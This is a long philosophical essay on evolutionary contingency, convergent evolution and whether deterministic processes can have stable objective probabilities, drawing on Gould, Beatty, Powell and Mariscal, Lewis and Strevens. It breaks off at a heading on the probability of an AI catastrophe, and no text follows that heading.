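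### The order of events

Order matters when an earlier event changes the effect of a later one, as when two mutations are each beneficial alone but harmful together. Orgogozo reports that in laboratory experiments, the resistance enzyme TEM-1 β-lactamase usually evolves through three beneficial mutations in a fixed order. A few lines first acquire other mutations that prevent these three from improving resistance, and those lines end up less resistant than the rest.

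Three mutations can occur in 6 orders, and nine can occur in 362,880. Researchers have so far systematically reordered only sets of three to nine mutations, so they know little about how often order matters over longer stretches of evolution.

An outcome can depend on the order of events without chance being involved, as when a fishery manager always stocks a lake with trout before pike. The order also makes the outcome contingent in the unpredictability sense only if the same starting point can lead to more than one order, as happens when mutations arise at random.

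### Rare large events

A rare event can change the conditions of survival for many species at once. The usual example is the asteroid impact at the end of the Cretaceous period. The Earth travels its own diameter along its orbit in about seven minutes, so a delay of about that long could have made the asteroid miss.

Rarity alone does not make such events avoidable in the long run. Suppose impacts of this size occur at random, once every 100 million years on average. The probability of at least one in 500 million years is

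1 − e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.99,

but the probability of one in any particular million years is only about 0.01. Nearly every replay would include a great impact, but the impacts would come at different times and strike different animals. The claim that mammals owe their success to an asteroid is therefore a claim about timing, and about which animals were alive when it struck.

An impact can also make survival partly a matter of luck. In *The Neo-Gouldian Argument for Evolutionary Contingency*, Wong argues that Gould never explicitly justified his premise that survival among the Cambrian animals was like a lottery. Wong thinks the best support for this premise comes from mass extinctions, which he considers chancy in at least three respects. He also argues that Gould's case still holds even though the Cambrian animals turned out to be less varied than Gould believed. Wong's argument makes the lottery premise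 more plausible, but it doesn't show that any particular extinction was a lottery.

The table shows which of Beatty's senses each source supports, assuming his rule that the environment changes in the same way in every replay.

| Source | Unpredictability sense | Causal-dependence sense |
|---|---|---|
| Chance events such as drift | Yes | Yes, if later evolution depends on which variants survived |
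| Chaos | Only if the description of the starting point is coarse | Yes, even for tiny differences |
| Order of events | Yes, if the order can vary from the same starting point | Yes, if an earlier event changes the effect of a later one |
| Rare large events | Only if chance affects which species survive | Yes |

If an asteroid is allowed to hit in one replay and miss in another, rare large events are also a source of contingency in the unpredictability sense.

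### Turner's reading of Gould

Turner disagrees with Beatty about which source of contingency Gould had in mind. Beatty names random mutation and the order of mutations as the sources of unpredictability, and says Gould's point has nothing to do with drift. Turner thinks Gould was mainly concerned with a process resembling drift on a larger scale, in which some species persist and others die out regardless of how well they fit their environment. McConwell and Currie quote Turner's definition: "Evolutionary contingency is the random or unbiased sorting of entire lineages."

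Random sorting can produce patterns that look like the result of selection. Suppose 100 species each found a group, and in every million years each species has a 10 per cent chance of splitting in two and a 10 per cent chance of dying out. After 100 million years, only about nine of the groups will still exist, with an average of eleven species each. About one surviving group in six will have only one or two species, and about one in sixteen will have thirty or more. A biologist who saw only the result might look for an advantage that explains the largest group's success, even though every species had the same chances of splitting and dying out.

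Gould had worked on models of this kind. In the 1970s he and several colleagues developed the MBL model, named after the Marine Biological Laboratory in Woods Hole. It simulated the splitting, persistence and extinction of lineages as random processes. Wong explains that its results were meant as a baseline. If the actual history of life resembled them, random processes might have largely shaped it. This background supports Turner's reading.

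Turner also requires the sorting to be unconstrained, because a random process can have an inevitable result. McConwell and Currie illustrate this with lineages that die out in a random order but would all eventually go extinct whatever the order.

Naming the sources of contingency shows that Beatty and Turner may not disagree. If Beatty is asking whether selection is enough to explain change within populations, and Turner whether it is enough to explain which large groups survive, both can be right. If they want to explain the same large-scale pattern, their dispute is empirical. Beatty would have to show that mutation makes a substantial difference at that scale. If Turner wanted to exclude mutation and drift, he would have to show that they make no such difference, but he has told McConwell and Currie that he does not want to exclude them.

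Beatty objects that Travisano and colleagues counted drift as well as mutation as "chance" in their experiment, while Turner objects that they left out the sorting of species. McConwell and Currie see no good reason to separate drift from mutation, because the experiment compared chance with adaptation, and neither drift nor mutation favours the variants that suit the environment. Turner's objection matters only if the experiment was supposed to reveal something about macroevolution. He himself notes that no experiment on populations could measure how much random sorting has occurred among species.

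Turner has the better case about which source of contingency Gould meant in his writings. Beatty himself introduces the unpredictability sense with the Cambrian lottery, in which whole lineages survive or die out by luck. But he lists only mutation and the order in which mutations occur as sources, and neither explains why one of two equally well-adapted lineages would survive an extinction and the other would not.

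## Convergent evolution as evidence about other possible histories

Nobody can rerun the history of animals to see which large groups survive, but separate lineages have often evolved similar forms. Dolphins evolved flippers, and so did ichthyosaurs, a group of extinct marine reptiles, although both descend from animals that walked on land. Many biologists treat such cases of convergent evolution as replays that nature has already run. Their argument has roughly this form:

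1. Several lineages evolved a similar trait independently.
2. Their starting points differed about as much as the starting points of other possible histories would.
3. So the trait would probably have evolved in many of those histories too.

The second step is the hardest to establish. Suppose someone finds ten of Beatty's marbles at the bottom of a bowl. If she knows they started in ten different places, she can conclude that the starting place made little difference. If they all started in the same place, she learns only that the outcome from that start is repeatable. Convergence from different starts is therefore evidence against contingency in the causal-dependence sense, while repetition from the same start is evidence only against contingency in the unpredictability sense.

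### Radical contingency and robust replicability

The philosopher Rachell Powell has examined this inference in several works since at least 2007. Powell and Mariscal call an outcome merely contingent if it depended on an event that might not have happened, even if that event was very likely. For example, life on Earth depends on nucleic acids, such as DNA, but these may form readily in asteroid impacts and be common in the universe. An outcome is radically contingent if it depended on events that would not recur in the vast majority of alternative histories. The view opposed to radical contingency, robust replicability, is that the large-scale outcomes of evolution would survive large changes in initial conditions.

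Both views are about how often an outcome occurs across possible histories, which can be very different from how often it occurs within one. If each of *n* lineages has an independent probability *q* of evolving a trait, the probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each lineage independently has a probability *q* of 0.01 of evolving a trait, the probability that at least one lineage evolves it is about 0.1 for ten lineages and more than 0.99 for five hundred. A trait that is very unlikely in any given lineage can therefore appear in almost every history if each history contains enough lineages.

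We could settle the dispute directly by observing many independent histories of life and counting the outcomes, but we know of only one history. Defenders of robust replicability reply that convergence provides many replications within it. Powell and Mariscal accept this for some convergences, but not for most of those biologists have collected.

They also argue that the reclassification of the Burgess animals does not help Gould's opponents. Robust replicability requires a contest in which better body plans beat worse ones, and there was no such contest if only a few body plans ever arose.

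### Repetition within a group

*Anolis* lizards evolved similar types on four islands, and Beatty, like Losos and colleagues, took this as evidence against Gould. Powell replied to Beatty in *Contingency and convergence in macroevolution* (2009). Powell also discussed the dispute in a chapter of the dissertation *Reading the Book of Life* (2008), arguing that much of the evidence people cite against Gould favours him.

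But every island's colonists were already anoles, so their shared way of developing from an egg might explain why similar types evolved. Powell and Mariscal therefore consider the lizards an invalid test of radical contingency. They use "Gouldian repetition" for cases where a trait evolves repeatedly because selection acts on inherited developmental machinery that could easily have been different, and "true convergence" for all other cases of repeated evolution.

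Stickleback fish are a clear example of Gouldian repetition. In isolated glacial lakes, they have repeatedly lost their pelvic armour because selection switched off the same gene, *Pitx1*. If evolution were replayed from these fish, they would probably lose the armour again, but if it were replayed from before fish existed, armoured sticklebacks might never evolve. Powell makes a similar point about sabre teeth, which evolved in both marsupial and placental mammals. They may require a mammal's skull, or at least a vertebrate's, and neither was bound to evolve.

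Powell and Mariscal describe a mixed system, in which evolution is repeatable within groups but not across them. Suppose a body plan arises in one history in a thousand, and a trait can evolve only in animals with that plan. Each time such animals colonise an island, they evolve the trait with a probability of 0.9. A biologist in a history where the body plan arose, surveying 20 islands the animals have colonised, will find the trait on about 18 of them. She might conclude that the trait would evolve in nearly every history, although at least 999 in a thousand lack it. Surveying more islands would not correct the mistake, because she would expect the same result if the body plan arose in every history.

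Gould expected some repetition within groups, as with the feeding appendages of crustaceans. Robust replicability also predicts this, so the repetition supports Gould's view only if lineages outside the group faced the same problem and did not evolve the same solution.

### Conditions for a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, researchers look for cases that already differ in the factor they want to study but are otherwise similar. For example, ecologists have compared how plants and animals recolonised islands after volcanic eruptions. To test whether an outcome depended on inherited development, biologists need lineages that develop differently but face similar problems.

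Powell and Mariscal assess a convergence by its specificity, independence and scope. Specificity is the number of features that the separate cases share. The palaeontologist George McGhee predicted that any large, fast swimmers in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa would look very similar to a porpoise or a shark. If he meant only that they would be streamlined, Gould would hardly have disagreed, because physics favours that shape in water. The evidence for a closer resemblance is weak, because closer resemblances occur only among vertebrates. A squid, for example, is streamlined but otherwise looks little like a shark.

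Cases of convergence are more independent when they rely less on shared developmental machinery. Biologists can judge this roughly by how distantly related the lineages are, or disable a gene to find out what it contributes. Scope concerns how common the necessary conditions are. Flowers specialised for pollination by beetles have evolved more than 20 times, but they could evolve only where there were beetles. Water-carrying vessels have wider scope, even though they evolved far fewer times, because they depend on the physics of water, which is the same everywhere.

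The table applies these criteria to five of their examples.

| Repeated trait | Specificity | Independence | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of pelvic armour in sticklebacks | High | Low: the same inherited gene | Narrow: needs these fish |
| Red, odourless flowers that attract hummingbirds | High | Probably low: all are flowering plants | Narrow: needs nectar-feeding birds |
| Streamlined bodies | Low | High | Wide: needs mobile animals in water |
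| Eardrums in insects and vertebrates | Fairly high | High | Wide: sound is common |
| Image-forming eyes | High | High, but disputed | Wide: light is common |

The number of times a trait has evolved is therefore a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. Ant mimicry has evolved more than 70 times in insects and spiders, but every case depended on the existence of ants. The degree of resemblance can also mislead, since close relatives may look alike because they inherited the same constraints.

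Powell and Mariscal do not say how specific a trait must be before its repetition contradicts Gould, and they admit that both sides have left this vague. Their criteria are better for ranking the evidence than for settling the dispute. Not every case of true convergence depends on selection. The hammerhead ribozyme, an RNA molecule that cuts itself, has evolved many times, possibly because many different sequences produce it.

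### Camera eyes and their shared genes

Vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, both evolved camera eyes. This is much stronger evidence than the sticklebacks, because the two groups are only distantly related and their eyes develop differently. But eyes throughout the animal kingdom depend on shared genes. One of them, *Pax-6*, triggers eye development in vertebrates and arthropods. The common ancestor of all animals with matching left and right sides probably also had the two types of light-sensitive cell that eyes use. Camera eyes might therefore be Gouldian repetition on a larger scale.

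Powell and Mariscal reply that this ancestor probably had no complex eyes, even if it had the gene and the cells. They also argue that *Pax-6* starts the process but does not determine the features that make the eyes similar. Powell's dissertation puts this kind of point in terms of "screening off". A nearer cause N screens off a more distant cause D from an effect E if D makes no further difference once N is present:

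P(E | N and D) = P(E | N).

Shared machinery that only starts the development of an eye would not explain why separate lineages have eyes with the same arrangement of lens and retina. To show that camera eyes are Gouldian repetition, a critic would have to show that the shared machinery produces this arrangement, and that the machinery could easily have been different.

This answer works well for the shape of the eye but less well for the light-sensitive cells, which every eye needs. Powell and Mariscal note that something that originated only once need not have been improbable, but they leave open whether light-sensitive cells would evolve again. Camera eyes are therefore good evidence about replays that start with light-sensitive animals, but much weaker evidence about replays that start with the first living cells.

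A recent computer model suggests that shared genes can themselves result from convergence. In *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026) simulated the evolution of a new organ controlled by 50 regulatory genes, which affect how strongly other genes act. Twenty lineages evolved towards the same target, and the researchers varied the number of traits in it.

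The idea is easier to see with two genes, whose levels of activity are *x* and *y*. If selection requires only that

x + y = 10,

one lineage can end at 1 and 9 and another at 7 and 3. If it also requires that

2x + y = 14,

the only solution is an *x* of 4 and a *y* of 6, wherever the lineages started. In one set of simulations, the lineages first drifted apart and then came under selection for the same target. The more traits the target included, the more similar their gene activity generally became. Distant lineages could therefore come to use the same genes in similar ways, even if their common ancestor had no such organ.

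This weakens the objection from shared genes but does not remove the influence of ancestry, because every lineage in the model has the same 50 genes. In these simulations the genes also have the same effects in each lineage. If one lineage's second requirement changed to *x* + 2*y* = 14, its solution would change to *x* = 6 and *y* = 4. When Jiang and colleagues allowed the genes' effects to evolve, gene activity differed more between lineages. A history with other regulatory genes might have had a different solution, or none. The model is also deliberately simple, so it shows how such convergence could happen but not how often it has happened in real animals.

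### Convergence in genes and proteins

Species can independently evolve the same trait through the same genetic changes or through different ones. *The genetic foundations of convergent traits*, a 2026 review by Allard and Kumar, describes examples of both. Many species have evolved resistance to tetrodotoxin, a nerve poison, through identical changes to the same sodium channel protein in muscle. Many high-altitude birds have evolved haemoglobin that binds oxygen more tightly, but mostly through changes unique to each species.

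The identical changes probably recur because all the species inherited much the same channel, and few changes to it block the poison without stopping the channel from working. They show what would probably happen in other histories that had this channel, so being more specific doesn't make them better evidence against Gould. The birds inherited haemoglobin too, but their case shows that evolution can reach one function by many routes, which makes the function more robust and the particular changes more contingent.

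Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that genetic convergence is generally less common between distant relatives than between close ones. This fits Powell's warning about close relatives, which often evolve in similar ways partly because they start with similar genes.

Genetic similarities can also arise by chance. Suppose two species have both changed at the same 900 sites in their proteins, and three new versions of each site are equally likely. About 300 of the changes will match even if the species have no special trait in common.

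Bats and toothed whales evolved echolocation separately. One study reported signs of convergence in more than 200 places in the genomes of echolocating mammals. Other researchers used the same approach to group echolocating bats with animals that do not echolocate, such as cows, and found similar levels of convergence, so most of the original signal could have been background noise. Experiments on individual hearing genes have provided better evidence, especially for prestin, a protein that mammals need to hear high frequencies. Researchers using some recent machine-learning methods have also found more hearing genes than expected among the genes that converged.

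### Lineages that never evolved the trait

Collections of convergent traits usually omit the lineages that did not converge. Powell and Mariscal mention roughly 70 lineages with eyespots, simple patches that detect light. The vast majority never evolved an eye with a distinct lens, which suggests that non-convergence is much more common than convergence.

Their reply is that radical contingency concerns how often a trait appears across histories, not how many lineages evolve it in each one. If each of 70 lineages had an independent probability of 0.05 of evolving a lens, at least one would do so with a probability of

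1 − 0.95⁷⁰ ≈ 0.97.

This is a good reply to Gould's suggestion that the human mind would probably never arise again in a thousand replays, if we apply the same standard to eyes. Even a few cases of true convergence can refute a claim that extreme. But to estimate a trait's probability, as Wong's account requires, we also need to count the failures, because three successes in 70 attempts are much weaker evidence that the trait is probable than three in four.

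Powell and Mariscal object that it is often unclear which lineages should count as failures. For instance, a lineage without a lens may have lived where a lens would have been useless. They are right, but this uncertainty also makes it harder to draw conclusions from the successes, because nobody knows how many attempts there were.

The calculation also assumes that the lineages evolved independently. Powell and Mariscal suggest that eyes probably helped to start active predation in the Cambrian, which led other groups to evolve eyes to compete. If so, several origins of eyes could trace back to a single event, even if the lineages shared no developmental machinery. In a history without the first good eyes, the later ones would have been less likely. Early eyes can also make later ones less likely, since animals that already see well may leave little room for newcomers. Counting origins could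 therefore overestimate or underestimate how robust the trait is.

### One planet and one ancestry

Every known case of convergence comes from Earth, and all known life has a common ancestor. How much this matters depends on which histories a claim covers. A replay from the Burgess fauna would start on the same planet with animals of the same ancestry, so both are part of the starting point. For claims about life elsewhere, either could be an unrecognized cause of a convergence. Powell and Mariscal accept that nobody can rule this out without data from other planets.

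Even for a replay on Earth, the surviving lineages may not be typical of those that could have survived. Insects and vertebrates evolved eardrums separately, long after the Cambrian. Whether this suggests that the descendants of other Burgess animals would have evolved them too depends on why some designs survived and others didn't. If survival was a lottery, as Gould thought, the survivors are a random sample of the original designs, and what they later evolved is a fair guide to what the others might have evolved. But if they survived because of some shared advantage, that advantage might also have made eardrums more likely. Gould's lottery would therefore strengthen the case that other lineages would have evolved eardrums, even though it made the survival of any particular design a matter of luck.

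### Bodies and minds

Powell, Mikhalevich and Clayton note in *Convergent minds* that Gould's thesis was mainly about the body plans of animals. It could therefore be true of body plans but false of minds. Powell's *Contingency and Convergence* (2020) partly defends radical contingency, mainly for body plans, but treats cognition as a possible exception.

Powell's argument starts from senses that form images of the surroundings. Her project summary, *Theoretical Implications of Convergent Evolution*, lists vision, echolocation and electrolocation, which uses electric fields, and connects them with complex behaviour and cognition. Powell and Mariscal suggest that physics allows only a few kinds of energy to carry detailed images in real time, and that animals need brains to process those images. If such senses tend to evolve, brains capable of using them may too. But Powell thinks the abilities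 behind cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what earlier ones learned, are contingent and probably very rare.

This argument is strong for minds that can locate objects and act on what they perceive, but weaker for more humanlike abilities, because an animal can see well without being able to reason or plan like a person. It could also lead us to treat human abilities as the standard for judging other animals. Powell and Mikhalevich (2023), in *Wonderful Mind*, reject the idea that evolution progresses towards humans. They argue that contingency and convergence together count against this idea, and that it also underlies resistance to recognising minds that evolved separately from ours. If octopuses evolved complex minds by a different route, such minds are not the final stage of a progression towards humans.

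In January 2026, Powell said on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast that the dispute over contingency was still unresolved. She warned against what she calls the bundling fallacy, the assumption that traits found together on Earth would occur together elsewhere. The film *Arrival*, for example, gives its intelligent aliens bodies like those of octopuses or squid. Even if intelligence and tentacles were each likely to evolve, they might not be likely to evolve in the same animal. Powell also pointed out that no trait is always favourable. Intelligence helps in some environments, but in others an animal does better by grazing on food that is easy to find.

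Human intelligence is especially poor evidence of how often intelligence evolves, because we could ask the question only on a planet where intelligence had evolved. Octopus intelligence is better evidence, because we could have asked the question even if octopuses had never become intelligent. But humans and octopuses probably inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor, so the comparison is evidence mainly about histories in which animals already have nerve cells.

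## Determinism, objective chance and when a probability is stable

Convergent evolution is evidence about how often an outcome would occur in other possible histories. But if determinism is true, the complete state of the world in the Cambrian allowed only one later history, so there may seem to be no other possible histories for the evidence to be about.

If determinism is true, an exact replay would repeat history exactly, so no outcome would be contingent in Beatty's unpredictability sense, but outcomes would still depend on earlier events, which is his other sense. Deterministic laws imply what follows from states that never occur as well as from those that do, so an astronomer can calculate where a comet would have gone if it had passed further from Jupiter. Beatty's complaint that an altered start requires a minor miracle concerns how the different state came about, not what would follow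 from it.

### What the replay requires

Beatty's 2006 account of contingency as unpredictability did not depend on indeterminism, but his later work ties contingency to real chance. In his essay for *Extinct*, Beatty cites Gould's complaint that his undergraduates answered any mention of real chance with Laplace's view that apparent chance only reflects our ignorance. The complaint is good evidence that Gould did not assume determinism, but it does not show that his argument about the Burgess animals depends on real chance.

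Powell and Mariscal agree that rewinding the tape would be trivial in a deterministic world, but deny that this shows whether an outcome was accidental or lawlike. Radical contingency concerns all the histories that the laws of nature permit, including ones with different starting points, so it requires neither indeterminism nor chaos. It does require some way of weighting those histories, which determinism does not supply.

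So the unpredictability sense is compatible with determinism only if "the same starting point" covers many physical states. It is harder to determine whether the probabilities of what follows from such a starting point are facts about the world or only measures of ignorance.

### One state with several futures

List and Pivato's *Emergent Chance* (2015) shows how a coarse-grained state can have several possible futures in a deterministic world. A coarse-grained state groups many detailed states together, as "liquid water" covers countless arrangements of molecules. Two detailed histories can pass through the same groups until some time and through different groups afterwards. The coarse-grained history then branches, even though each detailed history has only one possible future.

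In their example, the detailed state is a number *s* between 0 and 1. If *s* is at most ½, the next state is 2*s*. Otherwise it is 2 − 2*s*. The coarse-grained description records only whether *s* is in the lower half of the range (A) or the upper half (B). A system that starts at 1/7 goes to 2/7, 4/7, 6/7 and back to 2/7, so the record is A, A, B, B, A. The table shows the first two letters for every possible start.

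| Starting number | First letter | Second letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to ¼ | A | A |
| ¼ to ½ | A | B |
| ½ to ¾ | B | B |
| ¾ to 1 | B | A |

Either letter can follow any recorded sequence of letters, however long. A finer description does not remove the branching. When List and Pivato divide the range into four groups and then eight, each group still has two possible successors.

Grouping the states makes several futures possible but doesn't determine how probable each one is. Each row of the table covers a quarter of the range, so a natural choice is to give each letter a probability of ½ at every step, as with a fair coin. List and Pivato acknowledge in a footnote that the same branching histories are compatible with other probabilities.

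Suppose high starting numbers are more common than low ones, with a density that rises in a straight line from 0 at one end of the range to 2 at the other. The probability that the first letter is A is then ¼. The second letter is A if the system starts in the lowest quarter of the range (probability 1/16) or the highest quarter (probability 7/16), which add up to ½. The probability of A stays at ½ for every later letter, so the uneven density changes the probability of A only for the first letter.

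### The case against chance in a deterministic world

David Lewis, in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, holds that a deterministic world contains no chances except 0 and 1. His view of chance centres on what he calls the Principal Principle, which says roughly that someone who knows the chance of an event should believe in it to exactly that degree. The principle leads to an argument against any other chances:

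1. Someone who knows the chance of an outcome at a given time should match her degree of belief to it, however much she also knows about history up to that time.
2. In a deterministic world, the complete history up to that time and the laws of nature imply whether the outcome will occur.
3. So someone who knew both would have a degree of belief of 0 or 1.
4. So the chance is 0 or 1.

Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, adds that chance has to connect in the right way with possibility, time, laws and causes as well as with belief. For instance, an event with a chance above 0 has to be possible. He argues that in a deterministic world only chances of 0 and 1 meet all these requirements.

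List and Pivato accept nearly all of Schaffer's requirements but apply them to one level of description at a time. If the outcome is coarse-grained, the history must be coarse-grained too, and a complete record of As and Bs does not determine the next letter. They call step 2's use of the detailed history a category mistake. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, starts from the laws of sciences other than fundamental physics. He argues that some of these laws would be probabilistic even in a deterministic world, and that the probabilities they give function as chances.

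Neither reply implies that every uncertainty is an objective chance. List and Pivato describe a gambler who throws two dice. Before the throw, the coarse-grained chance of two ones is 1/36. Once the dice have landed behind a screen, the chance is 0 or 1, although someone who cannot see them should still have a degree of belief of 1/36. Similarly, detectives who give a probability of 1/3 to Jones having committed a murder are expressing ignorance, because a complete record of what people have done would settle the question, though it would not settle how many pockets thieves will pick at the railway station next week.

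But the charge of a category mistake goes too far. Gallow's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* describes a coin-tossing machine that controls each toss so precisely that a coin placed heads up lands heads up. "Heads" is a coarse-grained outcome, but a gambler who knows how the machine works and still accepts even odds against heads is making a mistake, because she ought to combine the coarse-grained and detailed levels. David Kinney makes a related objection. He argues that the case for emergent chance depends on one way of relating coarse-grained events to detailed ones, and that an alternative blocks it.

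Lewis offered determinists a substitute for chance that he called "counterfeit chance". It requires dividing the possibilities into natural groups, such that people can to some extent find out in advance which group contains the actual one but cannot feasibly find out more. The counterfeit chance of an outcome is the degree of belief that would be reasonable for someone who knew the right group. Lewis thought this was adequate for gamblers who believe in determinism, but objected that it has no definite value unless something settles which grouping to use.

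Much of this dispute is about the word "chance". As Gallow says, someone who denies that there are chances in a deterministic world may accept all the same claims once we call them claims about epistemic probability. But part of the dispute is substantive. A casino that used a loaded die could hardly defend itself by saying that nobody knew, because the die's uneven weight makes some numbers come up more often whatever anyone believes. It is more useful to ask when the physical process restricts a probability so tightly that the choice of grouping and starting distribution hardly matters.

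### The method of arbitrary functions

Johannes von Kries, Henri Poincaré and Eberhard Hopf, among others, looked for the answer in how a process turns starting conditions into outcomes, an approach that became known as the method of arbitrary functions. Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, explains it with a wheel of fortune that has equal red and black sections. The speed at which a croupier spins the wheel determines which colour stops at the pointer. As the speed increases, the result alternates between red and black, so the range of speeds divides into alternating red and black strips.

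Suppose for simplicity that every strip has the same width, *d*. The croupier does not always spin at the same speed, and the density of her speeds (the probability per unit of speed) has a single peak of height *M*. Then

|P(red) − ½| ≤ dM.

To see why, go through the strips in order of speed, adding the probability of each red strip and subtracting that of each black one. The probabilities rise towards the peak and fall after it, so neighbouring strips largely cancel. What remains cannot be more than the probability of the most probable strip, which is at most its width times the greatest density, or *dM*. Red and black therefore differ by at most *dM*, which puts red within *dM* of ½. (It is in fact within half of *dM*, but the simpler limit is enough here.)

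Two croupiers tend to spin at different speeds. The first spins at speeds between 10 and 30, with a probability density that rises linearly to 0.1 at 20 and then falls linearly. The second has the same distribution centred on 28. On the wheel with wide strips, speeds from 16 to 24 give red and speeds from 24 to 32 give black.

| Width of strips | Limit *dM* | Probability of red, first croupier | Probability of red, second croupier |
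|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | Between 0.49 and 0.51 | Between 0.49 and 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

A limit of 0.8 is useless because no probability is more than 0.5 away from ½. With narrow strips, the two croupiers have almost the same probability of red, as would any other croupier whose density has a single peak, no higher than 0.1.

Sensitivity to initial conditions can produce a stable probability. With narrow strips, a change of 0.1 in the speed is enough to reverse the result. On Ben-Menahem's scale each result is highly contingent, yet the probability of red hardly depends on the croupier. With wide strips, most results would stay the same after a larger change in speed, but the probability depends heavily on the croupier.

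Sensitivity has this effect only if the outcomes alternate evenly. Strevens calls a process microconstant if the same proportion of starting conditions within any small range leads to a given outcome, and he calls that proportion the strike ratio. On a wheel with one red section for every two black ones, the strike ratio for red is a third, and the probability of red is very nearly the same. A two-well bowl, by contrast, has only one boundary, so the probability that a marble ends in the right-hand well depends directly on how often people release it on that side.

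On a real wheel, the strips vary in width. Gallow considers a wheel with 36 pockets that slows down at a constant rate *δ*. If its initial speed is *V*, it turns through V²/2δ before stopping, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. The strips therefore get narrower as the initial speed increases, which makes a hard spin fairer than a weak one.

Poincaré showed that the probability of red approaches ½ as the number of pockets grows without limit, and Hopf showed the same as friction falls to zero. Both results hold for any starting distribution that has a density, however narrow its peak. Gallow doubts that we can learn anything about actual wheels from such limits. A similar result holds as the speed goes to infinity, but a wheel spinning at close to the speed of light would vaporise before stopping. The inequality above avoids this objection because it gives a margin of error for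 a wheel with a finite number of strips, spun by a croupier of ordinary strength.

The method still needs a distribution of speeds. Strevens thinks the frequencies of actual speeds can supply it, Gallow uses reasonable initial degrees of belief about the speeds, and others treat the starting distribution as a law of nature. These are seriously different accounts of what probabilities are, but when the strips are narrow, each distribution gives red a probability close to ½ unless it has a tall, narrow spike.

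### A definition of stability

An objective probability is stable if it stays nearly the same under reasonable changes in the distribution of starting conditions and in the set of cases compared. To measure this, an investigator lists the distributions and sets of cases she considers reasonable, calculates the probability of the outcome for each combination, and subtracts the lowest value from the highest. The smaller the gap, the more stable the probability. For the wheel with narrow strips, the gap is at most 0.02 among croupiers whose distributions have a single peak of at most 0.1. For the wheel with wide strips, the two croupiers in the table alone produce a gap of 0.28. The investigator should make her list before calculating, because otherwise she could make any probability look stable by leaving out combinations that give different values.

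A steady frequency in the past is not enough to show that a probability is stable. Strevens imagines a country that has had 200 presidents, 20 of them called James. The frequency is 10 per cent, but there is no reason to think that another long series of elections would have produced it again. But another 500 draws from an urn with equal numbers of red and white balls would probably give about half red, because the contents of the urn and the way of drawing make that result likely.

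### Too few alternations

A probability can be unstable because the starting conditions vary too little for the process to smooth them out. Gallow calls this "the problem of all too arbitrary functions". A croupier with perfect control could make even a wheel with narrow strips stop on black every time, just as the coin-tossing machine always produces heads. Historical turning points often resemble a wheel with only two strips. If a battle depends on whether reinforcements arrive before dark, the probability of victory is the probability that they arrive in time, and nothing about the battle makes that probability stable.

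The best reply is that over a longer period, the outcome can alternate more often as the starting conditions vary, because some processes, such as chaotic ones, keep enlarging small differences. In the example with the letters A and B, the strips of starting numbers that lead alternately to each letter halve in width at every step. By the eleventh letter they are about a thousandth wide, so even a probability density over the starting numbers with a peak of 10 gives A a probability within 0.01 of ½. An outcome can therefore have a stable probability if we start the calculation far enough back, but not if we start just before the event.

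Whether this reply works depends on the process. A marble in a two-well bowl stays in its well no matter how much time passes. More time also doesn't help if there is only one starting state. For example, a system that always starts at exactly 1/7 eventually repeats A, B, B forever, so only a third of its letters are A.

### Reference classes that disagree

Suppose a historian counts 30 crises between great powers, 3 of which led to a general war. Five of the crises arose after the powers had formed two rival alliances, and 2 of those led to war. The frequency of war is 0.1 in the larger class and 0.4 in the smaller one, and she may have good reasons for using either. If determinism is true, the probability of war is 0 or 1 in the class of histories that match ours in every physical detail up to a given crisis.

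Lewis gives the best reply. He says that counterfeit chances are definite if all the remaining candidates for the reference class "yield the same answers". For example, spins by one croupier, spins on Tuesdays and all spins of the wheel each give red about half the time, so nobody has to choose among these classes. His standard also excludes the class of exact matches, because nobody could find out in time which exact history is the actual one.

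This makes the answer depend partly on what people are able to find out. For someone who can read the settings of the coin-tossing machine, the class of all coin tosses is no longer a reasonable one. That dependence seems acceptable for wheels and coins. For the crises, the reply supports only a range from 0.1 to 0.4, so a historian who reported a single figure such as 0.25 would be claiming more than her evidence allows.

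### Earlier events without chances

Lewis also allows that some propositions may lack chances. Suppose that an outcome O depends on whether a king abdicates, and that no fact about the world gives his abdication a probability, even under a coarse-grained description. We can then say only that the probability of O lies between its probability if he abdicates and its probability if he does not. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, as in the strongly path-dependent tree, the range is too wide to be very informative. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, as in the weakly path-dependent tree, the range is much narrower, and if they are equal, the missing probability makes no difference. The missing probability therefore matters more when the outcome depends more on the earlier event. Causal dependence does not by itself make the outcome's probability unstable, but any problem with the earlier event's probability also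 affects the outcome's.

A defender of stable probabilities can point to the wheel, where the speeds need not have chances of their own because the limit *dM* holds for every density with a single peak no higher than *M*, wherever the density comes from. She can also argue that human decisions do have chances. List and Pivato argue that police can treat the pattern of crime in a city as a matter of chance, even if each crime is predetermined at some physical or neurological level. This is convincing for rates that result from many people's decisions, but much less so for one king's decision, unless enough kings are in similar positions to form a reasonable class.

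### Possibilities that did not exist before

All these calculations assume a fixed list of possible outcomes. Longo (2018), in *How Future Depends on Past and Rare Events in Systems of Life*, denies that biology has one, because past events can alter which quantities matter to what happens next. Tahar (2024), in *Historicity, Temporalities, and Causality*, attributes similar views to Maël Montévil and to Stuart Kauffman and Andrea Roli. She explains that researchers in quantum physics cannot predict a single result but can still give probabilities, whereas in evolution new kinds of process keep appearing. For example, the liver's regulation of glucose flow did not exist until animals with livers had evolved. Someone who studied the first cells could not have listed it as a possible outcome or given it a probability.

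An investigator can reply by choosing outcomes that cover every case, whatever evolves. For example, a lineage either will or will not have living descendants in ten million years, even if new organs appear. She can also argue that evolution changes only which descriptions are useful. List and Pivato assume that every coarse-grained state is a group of detailed physical states. On that assumption, the states that make up an animal with a liver may have belonged to the physicist's space of possibilities from the start, even though no biologist would yet have had a reason to group them together.

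This answers the claim that no list of outcomes is possible, but it does not give their probabilities. New organs and new competitors can change how long lineages survive, so an extinction rate calculated from past lineages may not apply to future ones. This problem is worse for longer forecasts. If few such changes arise in ten thousand years, the probability that a lineage survives that long may be fairly stable, even though the probability that it survives for ten million years is not.

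## Whether an AI catastrophe has a stable objective probability

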